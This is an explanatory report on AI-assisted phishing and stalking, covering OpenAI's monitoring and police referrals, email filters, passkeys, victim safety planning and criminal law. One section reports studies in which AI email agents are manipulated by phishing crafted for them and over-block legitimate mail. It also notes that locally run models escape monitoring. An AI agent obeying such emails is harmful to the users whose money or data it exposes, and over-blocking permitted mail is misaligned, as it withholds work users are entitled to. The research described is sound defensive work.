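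In October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would answer more cautiously when a user's recent chats contained signs of possible violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). The company also plans to let ChatGPT end conversations fixated on violence. Refusal would then depend partly on the account's history, so two people could get different answers to the same question.

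### Models on the attacker's own computer

Anyone can download an open-weight model. When an attacker runs one on their own computer, no company sees the requests and there is no account to close, so the only safeguard left is whatever the model learned to refuse in training.

Czybik and colleagues ran small models on their own hardware, and even these wrote tailored emails that one in ten recipients clicked on. OpenAI notes that China's strategy for covert online operations emphasises locally run Chinese models. The groups in its report still used ChatGPT, and OpenAI couldn't tell why.

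Criminals may use monitored AI services partly because they are convenient. The scam-compound insiders whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI relied on ChatGPT. Monitoring can therefore reach many criminals, but a company's list of banned accounts will always leave out those who avoided its service.

### Bans, alerts and the police

When reviewers find a serious enough violation, OpenAI aims to close the account at once. It may also ban the user's other accounts and try to block new ones. Users can appeal. Reviewers can also mistakenly restore an account that should stay closed. The woman suing OpenAI over her former boyfriend's delusions alleges that its safety systems deactivated his account and that employees restored it.

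OpenAI may also notify parents when a teenager shows signs of acute distress. In April 2026 it said it would soon let adults choose a trusted contact to receive similar notices. Both measures are meant to protect the user. OpenAI's published procedure does not include directly warning a person the user threatens.

OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". In 2025, Al-Sibai of Futurism quoted a narrower threshold, "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", and OpenAI then said only that it "may" make a report. The newer criteria don't require the user to have named the target, the means and the time. CADE Project reports that OpenAI doesn't automatically refer conversations about self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy.

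These criteria are designed for violence. A company would probably ban a romance scammer who is emptying someone's savings, or a stalker who sends relentless messages that contain no threat, without reporting either to the police.

OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no baseline for comparison. It also didn't break the number down, so outsiders can't tell how many referrals concerned stalking or how many were false alarms. Regular reports are due to begin in early 2027.

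OpenAI (2026) says in its policy on government requests that it discloses user data only in response to valid legal process or in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency requests for January to June 2026, along with 146 requests for content and 620 for other data. Unless emergency requests have risen sharply since then, OpenAI now contacts the police about emergencies far more often than it receives emergency requests from them.

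### What Darren Zhou told ChatGPT

Darren Zhou, 25, was a financial analyst at Goldman Sachs in West Palm Beach, Florida. In March 2026 his girlfriend of six months left him. She told him by phone because she was afraid of how he would react in person, according to Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), a Chinese account of the case. Zhou started talking to ChatGPT about the break-up, the places she often went and his jealousy of other men.

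His messages soon became violent. "I'm gonna kill her by the end of this month," he wrote, according to court documents quoted in Berrien's *ChatGPT Reports Man To FBI After Disturbing Threats*. He described waiting with flowers in the car park of her gym and, if she rejected him, shooting her and then himself. He also wrote about kidnapping and raping her, and threatened her family. Colton reports that he named weapons he claimed to have bought and gave details about tracking her schedule and location.

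Zhou was also harassing her directly at the time. She repeatedly blocked him, but he used apps to generate new numbers and kept contacting her. Lopez (2026) reports in *Young Man in Palm Beach Sentenced for Using ChatGPT* that he sent her pictures of guns, zip ties and latex gloves. On her 21st birthday he threatened to sexually assault her, and one of his messages that day contained only the name of the place where she was. She hadn't reported him. She later told investigators that she was frightened but had hoped it wouldn't get worse, and that she still had feelings for him.

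OpenAI's software flagged Zhou's ChatGPT conversations and passed them to human reviewers. In May the company made an emergency disclosure to the FBI, which gave the Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office about two months of Zhou's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. A deputy who read the messages said they showed a pattern of rehearsal and planning, not "vague emotional outbursts".

Officers went to check that the woman was safe, as ifeng's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026) reports. She had kept screenshots of the anonymous messages. Detectives compared them with the chat logs and found details that pointed to Zhou. Deputies arrested him on 29 May, about six days after the FBI passed on the records.

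He spent two days in jail before his release on a $100,000 bond, and Goldman Sachs dismissed him in June. Prosecutors charged him with aggravated stalking, written threats to kill or injure, and unlawful use of a two-way communication device. Together the charges carried up to 25 years in prison.

Zhou pleaded guilty to all three on 13 August. Judge Scott Suskauer withheld adjudication, so Zhou has no felony conviction on his record, and gave him eight years' probation. Zhou must wear a GPS ankle monitor for the first two years, complete a programme for domestic abusers, have a mental health evaluation and take random drug and alcohol tests. He may not possess weapons or contact the woman. Suskauer accepted the deal only because the woman had agreed to it.

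Zhou's lawyer attributed his behaviour to a mental health episode and said he hadn't owned any guns, according to Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*. OpenAI's reviewers couldn't check that from the chats. They also couldn't see the texts on the woman's phone, which gave detectives independent evidence of what he was doing.

The published accounts describe Zhou confiding in ChatGPT, not using it to write his texts. OpenAI noticed him because he wrote down what he wanted to do. A stalker who asked only for help rewording a message or identifying a street would be much less likely to be flagged.

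### What can happen without a report

In June 2025 OpenAI banned a user whose account its software had flagged for violent content. Reviewers considered telling the police but saw no credible and imminent planning. In February 2026 the same person carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company would have referred the account to the police under its current criteria. OpenAI found the attacker's second account only after the attacker's name became public.

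Nobody knows whether a police visit eight months earlier would have prevented the shooting. But the case shows that a ban alone can achieve little, since the attacker could use another account. Closing Zhou's account would likewise have left him free to keep texting his former girlfriend.

A referral can also alert the police when the victim hasn't contacted them. Lopez reports that in June 2026 OpenAI told the FBI about a man in Brazil who was planning to kill his eight-year-old son to avoid paying child support, and that the man was arrested before he could do it. A child in that position can't be expected to ask for help, but when the victim is an adult, a referral takes away their choice about whether to involve the police. That is easier to justify when there is a named target and a deadline, as in Zhou's case, than when the threat is vague.

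### Privacy, false alarms and people in crisis

According to Al-Sibai, many people were furious when OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that it might report users to the police. People tell chatbots things they would hesitate to tell a friend, and in Zhou's case the police received two months of chats. US law allows a company to disclose user data voluntarily in an emergency, but the company largely decides what to look for and when to report it. Huxiu criticises the lack of independent oversight. Some outside scrutiny has begun in Florida, where prosecutors have subpoenaed OpenAI's internal policies on threats and police reports, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*.

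False alarms are hard to avoid because so few users are dangerous. ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users in late 2025. If one in a million of them were planning to attack someone, and the software caught 90% of those 800 people while wrongly flagging 0.1% of everyone else (all three rates are invented), it would flag 720 dangerous users and about 800,000 harmless ones. If reviewers then recognised every dangerous user and mistakenly reported just one in a thousand of the flagged harmless ones, they would still send the police about 800 false reports along with 720 correct ones.

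OpenAI actually makes far fewer referrals than in this example, so it may be applying a strict standard, missing many threats or both. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that the tiny team reviewing disturbing messages can't keep up. Overworked reviewers may reach a real threat too late or misread someone who types "I could kill him" after a bad day at work.

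Fear of being reported may also stop people from talking about violent thoughts when talking might help. Huxiu compares this with the case of Tatiana Tarasoff in California, whose killer had told a therapist of his plan. The therapist informed the police but not Tarasoff. The state's supreme court later ruled that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect an identifiable person whom a patient seriously threatens. Critics of such a duty worry that patients will hide the thoughts they most need to discuss.

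A therapist, however, knows the patient and can ask another question before deciding, while OpenAI's reviewers work from a stranger's messages. That is a good reason to keep the threshold for reporting high and for the police to look for other evidence before arresting anyone, as they did with Zhou.

Nobody seems to have measured how many people stay silent because they fear being reported. If many do, the company will also lose some of the warnings it relies on. Zhou may not have known that OpenAI could report him, but someone who has read about his case can keep such plans out of ChatGPT or type them into a model that no company monitors.

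## Protections for people and organisations that are targeted

Defences that protect the login or payment itself hold up best against AI-written phishing, because a passkey or a phone call to the real supplier works however convincing the email is. Filters can catch most AI-written phishing in tests, but some also flag a lot of legitimate mail. In a large trial at a hospital group, staff training prevented fewer than two clicks per hundred emails. Stalking victims need different help, because most security advice is written for people whose attacker is a stranger.

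### Filters and false alarms

Heiding and colleagues used language models to detect phishing as well as to write it. They showed Claude 3.5 Sonnet 381 emails, including the sender's address, and asked how likely each one was to be suspicious. With a cut-off of 50%, it caught 353 of the 363 phishing emails (97.25%) and flagged none of the 18 legitimate ones.

Claude caught all 301 AI-written phishing emails and all nine written by experts. The ten it missed were everyday phishing emails, which the researchers had expected to be easy to catch. It often cited the sender's address as suspicious, so it might do worse when an attacker writes from a hijacked account. GPT-4o caught only 15% of the AI-written emails sent to the volunteers and wrongly flagged two legitimate emails.

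Eighteen legitimate emails are too few to measure a detector's false-alarm rate. A detector that wrongly flags 15% of legitimate emails would still flag none of the 18 about one time in 20.

Even a much lower false alarm rate causes problems, because phishing is rare in most inboxes. Suppose someone gets 1,000 legitimate emails a month and one tailored phishing email. A detector with a 1% false alarm rate flags 10 legitimate emails for every phishing email it catches, so 10 out of 11 warnings are wrong, and the reader may soon stop taking them seriously. For half the warnings to be right, the rate has to be about 0.1%. To be reasonably sure of a rate that low, researchers would have to test the detector on about 3,000 legitimate emails without a false alarm.

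*JEV vs. LLMs* (2026) compares a detector called Jev with three language models. The four systems caught 92–98% of the phishing emails, but only 65–71% of the emails they flagged were phishing. That share would be much lower in a real inbox, where phishing is rarer than in the test, in which about half of the emails were phishing. Jev's scores imply that it flagged about 38% of the legitimate emails, which would mean 380 false alarms a month in the example above.

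The German university's commercial filter flagged only one of 3,949 phishing emails from Czybik and colleagues. If their server was still on the filter's list of trusted senders, the result is little evidence of how well the filter works. But the researchers' explanation, that the emails read like ordinary correspondence, is plausible. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) cites an earlier study in which Gmail's spam filter and other common detectors became much less accurate after a language model reworded the phishing emails.

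Attackers can vary the wording of every email at almost no cost, but they tend to reuse sender names, web domains and servers. Czybik and colleagues note that the university could have used the sender names in their own campaign to block it reliably, though someone would first have had to notice the campaign.

### AI agents that read the mail

Some email programs now let an AI agent sort messages, draft replies or follow links. A phishing email can trick such an agent even if the user never sees the email.

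Litvak (2026), in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, tested 11 models on 2,000 artificial emails, half of them phishing, under ten sets of instructions. When the instructions put security first, the models let through an average of 7% of the phishing but blocked 57% of the legitimate mail. When the instructions put efficiency first, they let through 55% of the phishing and still blocked 26% of the legitimate mail. GPT-4o-mini let through from under 1% to 97% of the phishing, depending on the instructions. A company that tells its AI agent to be quick and helpful may therefore weaken its security without realising it.

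GPT-4o-mini did better when Litvak told it to check whether links led to the sender's own domain. It caught 93.7% of the phishing emails and blocked 3.8% of the legitimate ones. But nearly all the legitimate emails in the test linked to the sender's own site. The model blocked 72 of 100 legitimate emails that linked elsewhere, as invitations to video meetings often do. It also caught only 30% of the phishing emails whose links matched the sender's domain. Litvak concludes that models need outside information, such as a domain's registration date.

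Tan, Li and Zhao (2026), in *AgentPhishing*, found a similar weakness in newer models. Six agents caught every phishing email from older public collections and complied with none of the requests. The researchers then wrote emails adapted to how agents behave, using ordinary persuasion and no hidden commands. Of nine further agents, four caught fewer than 10% of the adapted emails and complied with more than 45%. Complying meant choosing to click, give information or draft an unsafe reply, though the agents didn't carry out these actions. Two of the first six agents, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, did nearly as well on the adapted emails as on the older ones.

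Good results on old phishing emails are therefore weak evidence that an agent is safe. The models may also have seen some of those emails in training. Until agents do better in tests on adapted emails, it makes sense to let them sort mail but require a person's approval before they send money, passwords or documents.

Better instructions may prevent many mistakes by AI agents. The password manager company 1Password tested six models as agents and gave them safety scores between 35% and 92%. When it added a 1,200-word guide to recognising threats, critical failures such as leaking a password fell from 65 to 2. The company designed both the test and the guide, so the improvement might be smaller on someone else's test.

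A model could also monitor a conversation and warn the user before any harm occurs. In *Beyond Detection*, Xu, Zafar and colleagues (2026) gave five models 240 rental-scam conversations, one message at a time. The models told the renter to check something, be careful or stop in anywhere from 0% to 96.3% of conversations. None of them openly endorsed a harmful step, so a model that never warned the renter would still look safe in a test that counted only bad advice.

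Some warnings also gave the wrong reason. A model might flag the deposit itself when the problem was that the payment was going to an unauthorised account. A renter who then confirmed that the flat and the deposit were genuine might feel reassured and pay the fraudster.

### What training achieves

Many employers send staff simulated phishing emails and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks. Ho, Mirian and colleagues tested this on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a hospital group in California (*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, 2025). They sent each employee one simulated email a month for eight months. Four randomly chosen groups saw different kinds of lesson when they clicked, and a fifth saw only an error page.

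Trained staff clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the untrained group. With so many people, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small. The content of the email mattered far more: 1.8% of recipients clicked on a fake Outlook password notice, while 30.8% clicked on a fake change to the holiday policy. Training made almost no difference to the click rate for the holiday email, which was 31.0% among untrained staff and 29.9–32.0% in the trained groups.

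One reason is that few people took in any training. Only those who clicked saw a lesson, typically about a tenth of recipients each time. More than half of the lessons ended within ten seconds, and staff completed only 24%. People who finished an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking later, but they may have been more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues think the lesson itself helped, because people who finished a plain web page showed no such benefit. Their argument is reasonable, but the researchers didn't choose at random who finished.

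The compulsory annual security course didn't help noticeably either. Staff who had just taken it clicked about as often as those who were overdue.

Other controlled studies have also found that training has little effect. Litvak cites an experiment by Rozema and Davis with 12,511 employees, in which neither lectures nor interactive training significantly reduced clicks. Ho and colleagues describe a study by Lain and colleagues in which people who received training did no better than people who got only emails warning of consequences for future mistakes. Much of the benefit of training may therefore come from the reminder it provides rather than its content.

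Training companies report much larger gains. ITPro's *Employee phishing training is working* reports that, by KnowBe4's measure, the share of staff who are susceptible falls from about a third to 4.8% after a year of training. A before-and-after comparison can't show how much of the fall comes from training, because the test emails may have become easier or staff may have learned to recognise them.

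Data from another training company show that the difficulty of the tests matters. Pistachio's *A Year of Phishing Behaviour in SMB and Mid-Market Organisations* draws on 2.47 million simulated phishing emails and follows 123,692 users at 648 organisations for a year. Clicks and leaked passwords peaked after about six months, when the tests were hardest, and then fell. Even among IT staff, 28.5% clicked at least once. The analysis excludes organisations without a full year of records, including any that gave up early, and the published summary mentions no untrained group for comparison.

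None of these simulations seems to have used emails tailored to individuals with facts from the web, so they don't show how well training works against that kind of phishing. Teaching people to spot spelling mistakes and strange greetings would be little use against it, but a rule such as "never log in through a link in an email" would still apply.

### Passwords given away and emails reported

Townsend (2026), in *Phishing Research Challenges Conventional Security Awareness Testing*, writes that Pistachio's analysis supports measuring leaked passwords and reports to the security team as well as clicks. In simulations that the security company Fortra ran with 14 million recipients, 5.42% clicked, 1.99% submitted a password and 10.5% reported the email (Campus Technology, *Phishing Report Emphasizes Importance of Building a Security Culture*, 2026).

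More than a third of the people who clicked then gave a password. The two AI phishing experiments didn't measure whether people did this. But many stolen passwords never earn the thief anything.

An employee who reports a phishing email can protect colleagues, because the security team can then search for similar emails and delete them. If 20 employees get the same email and each has a 10.5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 89%, compared with 10.5% if only one employee gets it. AI tailoring makes this defence harder because each email is worded differently, so the team has to search for a shared sender or domain instead. The survey by Francia and colleagues also suggests that people report detailed emails less often.

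### Why a passkey fails on a fake site

A passkey replaces the password with a pair of linked digital keys. The bank, for example, stores one key, which is no use to a thief. The other is secret and stays on the customer's device or in a password manager that copies it to the customer's other devices. Logging in works like this:

1. The bank's site sends the browser a random number, which is different every time.
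2. The browser tells the device which domain is asking, and the device looks for a passkey created for that domain.
3. The customer unlocks the passkey with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN.
4. The device uses the secret key to sign the random number together with a record of the domain.
5. The bank checks the signature with the key it stored.

A fake site fails at the second step, even if the customer doesn't notice that one letter in the address is wrong. It can copy the bank's design and pass on a random number from the real bank, but the browser still reports the fake site's domain, and the device has no passkey for that domain.

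A password with a code sent by text doesn't offer this protection, because the customer can type both into the fake site, which can enter them on the real one seconds later.

Passkeys would reduce the share of clicks that make money for an attacker, whatever the email says. Under Heiding and colleagues' formula, an AI attacker who could otherwise earn the US wage stops making a profit if the conversion rate falls from 2.35% to about 0.86%. If all the money came from stolen logins, passkeys would have to block about 64% of successful attacks to remove that profit, or about 95% if the attacker could otherwise earn only the global average wage.

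The protection disappears if the site still accepts a password, because an attacker can use a fake page to collect it. An attacker can also try account recovery if the site lets customers who lose a phone back in with an emailed link or a call to the help desk.

A passkey also can't help when the victim approves an attacker's request on the genuine site, as happened with EvilTokens. Organisations can switch off the code-based sign-in that EvilTokens abused, at least for staff who don't need it. Even after a secure login, malware on the victim's computer can steal the token that keeps them signed in.

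Czybik and colleagues recommend preparing for some attacks to succeed. An organisation can limit each account's access to what its owner needs and divide its network into separate parts, so that one stolen login doesn't open everything.

### Confirming a payment another way

Logging in securely doesn't protect someone who then sends money to a fraudster. If Tom in accounts gets an email saying that a supplier has changed banks, he can check by calling the supplier on the number in last year's contract. A fraudster who controls only the email account can't answer that call, however convincing the email was. If Tom calls the number in the email, or replies to ask whether it is genuine, he may reach the fraudster.

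The same check works against a cloned voice. A parent who gets a desperate call that sounds like their daughter can hang up and ring her usual number. Families can also agree on a question that only they can answer, provided the answer isn't on social media. Heiding and colleagues found that language models gave similar advice about suspicious emails, including confirming the request through a second channel.

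A company can make such checks routine by requiring a second person to approve large payments or changes to bank details. At the New York investment bank, the back office stopped the transfer. A fixed rule also makes it easier for an employee to resist a supposed boss who demands secrecy, because the employee doesn't have to accuse anyone of lying.

Banks can delay a first payment to a new account, which gives the victim time to talk to someone and the bank time to look for signs of a mule account. If one such payment in 10,000 were fraudulent (an invented rate), a one-day delay would inconvenience 9,999 honest payers for every fraud, though their payments would still arrive. Limiting delays to large or unusual payments would affect fewer people, but fraudsters could respond by asking for smaller amounts.

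A day's delay is less likely to help a victim of romance-baiting. After weeks of friendly messages, the victim may ignore the bank's warning and confirm the payment, particularly if the fraudster has told them to expect the warning. The victim also has no real supplier to call. A relative or bank employee who asks how the victim met the fraudster is more likely to expose the fraud than an on-screen prompt to confirm the payment.

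### Taking information offline

People can ask data brokers and people-search sites to delete their details, or pay a service to send the requests. The results vary a lot, and some sites make the process harder than others. Relatives' listings can still reveal a shared address. A broker that buys new records may also list the person again a few months later, so searching again then is a more reliable check than a confirmation email.

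For phishing, the German experiment suggests a rough limit to the benefit of removing personal details. If attackers had no details left to tailor emails with, the click rate would fall from 10.4% to the 5.9% that generic emails achieved among similar staff, a drop of about 43%. Better models would make tailoring more effective and so increase the possible benefit of removal. But removing half of someone's details may achieve very little, because one accurate fact is enough for a believable email.

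Many employers also have good reasons to publish staff names and email addresses. Czybik and colleagues suggest that they publish only the details the public needs. A university might list a lecturer's subject and office phone number but not a diary of conference trips.

Removal matters more for someone hiding from a stalker, because a single address can put them in danger. It is most useful after a move, before the new address has spread. It can't erase an address the stalker has already saved or stop a mutual friend from mentioning the new town.

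### When the attacker knows the victim

Standard security advice can fail, or even make things worse, when a stalker has lived with the victim or shared devices with them.

| Usual advice | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Change your passwords | The stalker is still signed in on an old tablet or controls the recovery email address |
| Turn on login codes | The codes also appear on a shared device |
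| Use a passkey | The stalker knows the phone's PIN, or the passkeys copy to a family account |
| Block the person | The stalker uses new numbers, and the victim may miss a warning of danger |
| Remove the tracking app | The stalker notices that it has stopped working, and evidence disappears |

Leaving a device behind, as the woman Refuge calls Mina did with her smartwatch, doesn't help if the stalker can still get into the accounts linked to it. Anyone fleeing an abuser needs to check every account that can show a location, including those for cars, children's tablets and home cameras.

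The order of the steps matters too, because a stalker who suddenly loses access may realise that the victim is preparing to leave and become more dangerous. In safety planning, the victim and a trained advocate work out what the stalker can see, what the stalker might notice and how the stalker might react. The victim might first use a friend's computer to create an email account that the stalker doesn't know about, then contact a helpline from there. Changes to the shared accounts can wait until the victim is somewhere safe. In an emergency, calling the police comes first.

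Specialist clinics can help survivors check their phones and accounts for unwanted access, as trained volunteers do at the Clinic to End Tech Abuse in New York. A spyware scan isn't enough, because a stalker who knows the password can read messages through the ordinary app. Clinics can't easily test their advice in a controlled trial, since withholding help from half of the survivors could put them at risk.

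### Keeping a record

A log shows the pattern behind messages that may look harmless one by one. An invented entry:

> At 8.10 am on 14 March, I got a text from an unknown number about my new running route. Only my sister and two people at the club knew I had changed it, and I haven't posted it anywhere. I saved a screenshot, kept the original message and told Sam at work.

The note about who knew the route may be as useful as the message. A language model can disguise the stalker's writing style, but the stalker still had to learn the route somehow. If the route was on a public running app, many more people could have sent the message.

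Screenshots should show the number or account, the date and the time. Keeping the original messages helps if someone later claims the screenshots are fake. The log is safest somewhere the stalker can't get to it, such as a new account used only on a safe device, or a notebook at a friend's home. The woman Zhou threatened had kept screenshots, which helped detectives identify him.

Victims of fake images or chatbots that impersonate them can save the page and its web address before asking the site to remove it. They may also want to warn people the stalker could involve. A manager who knows that fake nudes are circulating is less likely to open or forward them. If a chatbot or fake profile is giving out the victim's home address, neighbours and the local police need to know that strangers may turn up believing they were invited.

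Victims have to choose carefully whom they tell about these plans, because the stalker may be a trusted friend, as Strahler was to his first victim.

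## Criminal charges and civil claims against the perpetrator

Phishing and stalking were crimes long before generative AI. The offences mostly depend on what a person intended and did, so it rarely matters whether that person typed a message or had a model write it. Finding the perpetrator is usually harder than finding a law that applies, but AI does complicate the law in a few situations, such as when software sends a message its user never saw or when a false identity doesn't belong to a real person.

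### Phishing before anyone loses money

In the United States, federal prosecutors can charge most phishing as wire fraud. The crime is complete once the email goes out, even if the recipient deletes it unread. Other offences apply at different points in the attack.

| US offence | What prosecutors must prove | Earliest point in a phishing attack |
|---|---|---|
| Wire fraud | A scheme to get money or property through a significant deception, intent to defraud, and an electronic message across state or national borders | Sending the email |
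| Identity theft | Unauthorised use of a real person's identifying details, with intent to commit another crime | Sending the email in a real person's name |
| Aggravated identity theft | Unauthorised use of such details while committing certain serious crimes, including wire fraud | Sending the email in a real person's name |
| Computer misuse | Intentional access to a computer or account without permission, usually to obtain information | Trying the stolen password |

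Building a target profile from public pages is generally legal. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), a federal appeals court concluded that collecting data from public pages probably isn't unauthorised access. An attacker's research therefore becomes evidence of a crime only when it is connected to a fraud.

Existing criminal law covered a recent case involving a cloned voice. According to the Department of Justice's *Port St. Lucie Man Sentenced to 47 Months in Prison* (2026), David Sanchez of Florida posed as the online streamer N3ON to the organisers of a cryptocurrency project. He created accounts and signed agreements in the streamer's name, then sent an AI-generated recording of the streamer's voice to confirm his involvement. The organisers transferred about $260,000. Sanchez pleaded guilty to money laundering and aggravated identity theft. The identity theft charge carries a fixed two-year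 term on top of any other sentence, which made up just over half of his 47 months and would have been the same if he had used a forged letter instead of AI.

Identity theft is harder to prove when the perpetrator uses an invented person. The Supreme Court ruled in *Flores-Figueroa v. United States* (2009) that aggravated identity theft, which adds two years to a sentence, requires the defendant to know that the details belong to a real person. Prosecutors therefore can't get the extra two years if a scammer poses as an investment adviser with a generated face, voice and name, even if the name happens to be someone's, as long as the scammer doesn't know that. Wire fraud still covers both cases.

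Under Britain's Fraud Act 2006, a false statement can count as fraud even if the sender submits it to a system that responds without human involvement. Someone whose email tricks a company's AI agent into approving a payment can therefore commit fraud without deceiving a person. The offence carries up to ten years in prison and does not require anyone to lose money.

### The federal stalking statute

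The main US federal law on stalking is 18 U.S.C. 2261A, reproduced in WomensLaw's *18 U.S.C. § 2261A. Stalking*. One part covers people who travel across state lines to stalk someone. For stalking by phone or online, prosecutors have to prove four things:

1. The defendant intended to kill, injure, harass or intimidate the victim, or watched them for one of those purposes.
2. The defendant used the mail, an online service or another means of interstate communication.
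3. There was a course of conduct, which means at least two acts with a continuing purpose.
4. The conduct put the victim in reasonable fear of death or serious injury, or it caused substantial emotional distress, was an attempt to cause it, or could reasonably be expected to cause it.

The victim's fear can also be for a close relative, a partner or a pet. The usual maximum sentence is five years per count, but it is higher if the stalker uses a dangerous weapon or seriously injures the victim.

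Two acts is a low threshold. Percy Bryant, for example, called his victim 80 times in one day, KIRO 7 reports.

Before 2000, the federal stalking statute applied only to people who travelled and put the victim in fear of death or serious injury, according to amendment notes on GovInfo, the US government's publications site. Congress added surveillance in 2006. *Artificial Intelligence and Stalking and Harassment*, an article on the Vermont Law Review's site, describes AI as still "notably absent" from the federal law, while North Dakota has banned stalking with an AI-powered robot. The omission probably matters little, because chatbots and email agents work through online services that the statute covers.

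### An agent that sends the messages

Suppose Martin connects an AI agent to his former girlfriend's public running account. He tells it to text her from a new number whenever she posts, so that she knows he is watching. Then he forgets about it, and the agent sends 40 messages in a month.

Prosecutors need to prove that Martin himself had the required intent, and his written instruction is better proof of that than most evidence in stalking cases. His lawyer might argue that he committed only one act, setting up the agent, when the statute requires two. That argument would probably fail, because federal law treats someone who deliberately causes a criminal act as if they had performed it, and Martin arranged all the texts.

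Martin would be harder to convict if he had asked the agent only to help him get back in touch with her, and it had written every day and contacted her mother without being told to, because carelessness about what software might do isn't an intent to harass. But if he read her reply asking him to stop and left the agent running, a jury could infer intent from that.

### A chatbot that poses as the victim

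Suppose Neil makes a chatbot that poses as Anna, a colleague who turned him down. Neil never contacts Anna, but the chatbot flirts with strangers and gives them her address, and three men come to her door.

The federal stalking statute doesn't require a message to the victim, so a man who uses the internet to send strangers to her home can still be guilty. Prosecutors could show that he used an online service to cause her substantial distress through the strangers. In *United States v. Sayer* (2014), a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of a Maine man who had used fake online advertisements and profiles to send men to his former girlfriend's home. The court rejected his argument that the posts were protected speech.

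James Florence's chatbots did much the same thing as Neil's. All seven of his stalking counts used the part of the statute that covers emotional distress, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. But Florence pleaded guilty and had harassed his victims in many other ways, so the court didn't have to decide whether publishing a chatbot would have been enough by itself. Neil's lawyer could argue that Neil published his chatbot only once. Prosecutors would point to anything he did afterwards, such as adding details or copying it to another site.

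The men who believed Anna had invited them probably committed no crime, unless they refused to leave.

In *United States v. Yung* (2022), the federal appeals court in Philadelphia interpreted "harass" in the federal stalking law as distressing someone through threats, intimidation or something similar. Under that reading, a man who only circulated AI-written "psychological reports" about a former partner might not be guilty of federal stalking, even if they upset her, although she could sue him for defamation.

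### When a threat is a crime

The US Constitution limits how states can punish threats. Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer in Colorado who had never replied to him. When she blocked him, he opened new accounts. Some messages suggested that he was watching her ("Was that you in the white Jeep?"), and in one he told her to die. A jury convicted him under a state stalking law after prosecutors argued that a reasonable person would find the messages threatening.

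In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled seven to two that to punish someone for a threat, the state must show they were at least reckless, meaning they knew others might take their words as a threat of violence and sent them anyway. The ruling matters most for state laws that looked only at how a reasonable person would react. The federal stalking statute already requires intent.

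Someone who asks a model to write something terrifying and sends it unread is plainly reckless. But an AI agent might turn a plea for reconciliation into a threat without its user knowing, and prosecutors would then have to prove that the user was aware of the risk. They would face another difficulty if a chatbot had convinced a man that a woman secretly loves him, since he may honestly believe she welcomes his messages.

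The ruling leaves more room to punish repeated unwanted contact. Justice Sotomayor, who agreed with the outcome, suggested that prosecuting someone for such contact raises fewer free-speech concerns than prosecuting them for what the messages say. Sending a woman 40 texts about her running route from numbers she has never seen might therefore support a prosecution, even if no single text is a threat.

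### Britain and the European Union

In England and Wales, harassment is a crime under the Protection from Harassment Act 1997 if the offender knew or ought to have known that the conduct amounted to harassment, so Martin couldn't defend himself simply by saying he hadn't realised. Parliament added two specific stalking offences in 2012. The more serious one, which covers stalking that causes fear of violence or serious alarm or distress, now carries up to ten years in prison.

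The Act's examples of stalking include monitoring someone's use of the internet and publishing material "purporting to originate from a person". That phrase describes Neil's chatbot quite well, although Parliament wrote it long before today's chatbots existed.

Police in England and Wales can also ask a magistrates' court for a stalking protection order, even if nobody has charged the suspect. An order lasts at least two years and can forbid contact and require the suspect to attend a treatment programme, for example. Breaching one can lead to five years in prison. Because the police apply, the victim doesn't have to bring a case against the suspect.

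The EU's 2024 directive on violence against women gives member states until 14 June 2027 to put its offences into national law. It defines cyber stalking more narrowly than usual, as repeated technological surveillance of someone's movements and activities that is likely to cause serious harm. It classes threats, online mobs and doxxing as cyber harassment. The directive also covers publishing sexual images of someone, including AI fakes, without their consent when this is likely to cause serious harm.

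Doxxing is an offence under the directive only if the person publishing the details wants to incite others to cause physical or serious psychological harm. Neil might say that his chatbot invited men on a date and incited nobody to hurt Anna. A prosecutor could answer that strangers turning up at her door were the harm he wanted. The directive sets only a minimum, so national legislators can avoid this argument by writing a broader offence.

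### Protective orders

A protective order, or restraining order, is often the quickest remedy in the United States. A judge can issue a temporary order on the victim's account alone and a longer one after hearing both sides. Neither requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. KFI AM 640's *Judge Grants Sabrina Carpenter 5-Year Stay-Away Order From Alleged Stalker* (2026) describes a typical order, which requires a man to stay at least 100 yards from the singer for five years.

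Once a court order forbids contact, even a friendly message can be a crime. This makes prosecution easier when each message looks harmless on its own, as polished AI-written ones may. Orders often forbid indirect contact too, which should cover messages from an AI agent that the stalker set up, but an order that explicitly mentions automated messages would avoid a dispute about this. Federal stalking in breach of an order also carries at least a year in prison.

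Some stalkers ignore court orders. WPXI reports that two of Brett Dadig's 11 victims had protective orders that police say he violated. According to the Department of Justice, Sumit Garg sent thousands of emails and texts and tried to make his victims look like the stalkers. He continued despite court orders and jail until he went into federal detention, and a judge in Seattle sentenced him to nine years for cyberstalking. Such cases make the news more often than orders that work, so they don't show how often orders fail.

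### Suing for damages

A victim can sue for invasion of privacy, defamation or the deliberate infliction of emotional distress. Publishing a home address may not count as revealing a private fact if people-search sites already list it. A privacy claim is stronger against a chatbot that makes sexual offers in someone's name, because it presents that person falsely whatever is already public about them. California also prohibits impersonating a real person online to harm, intimidate, threaten or defraud, and its law allows both prosecution and a lawsuit.

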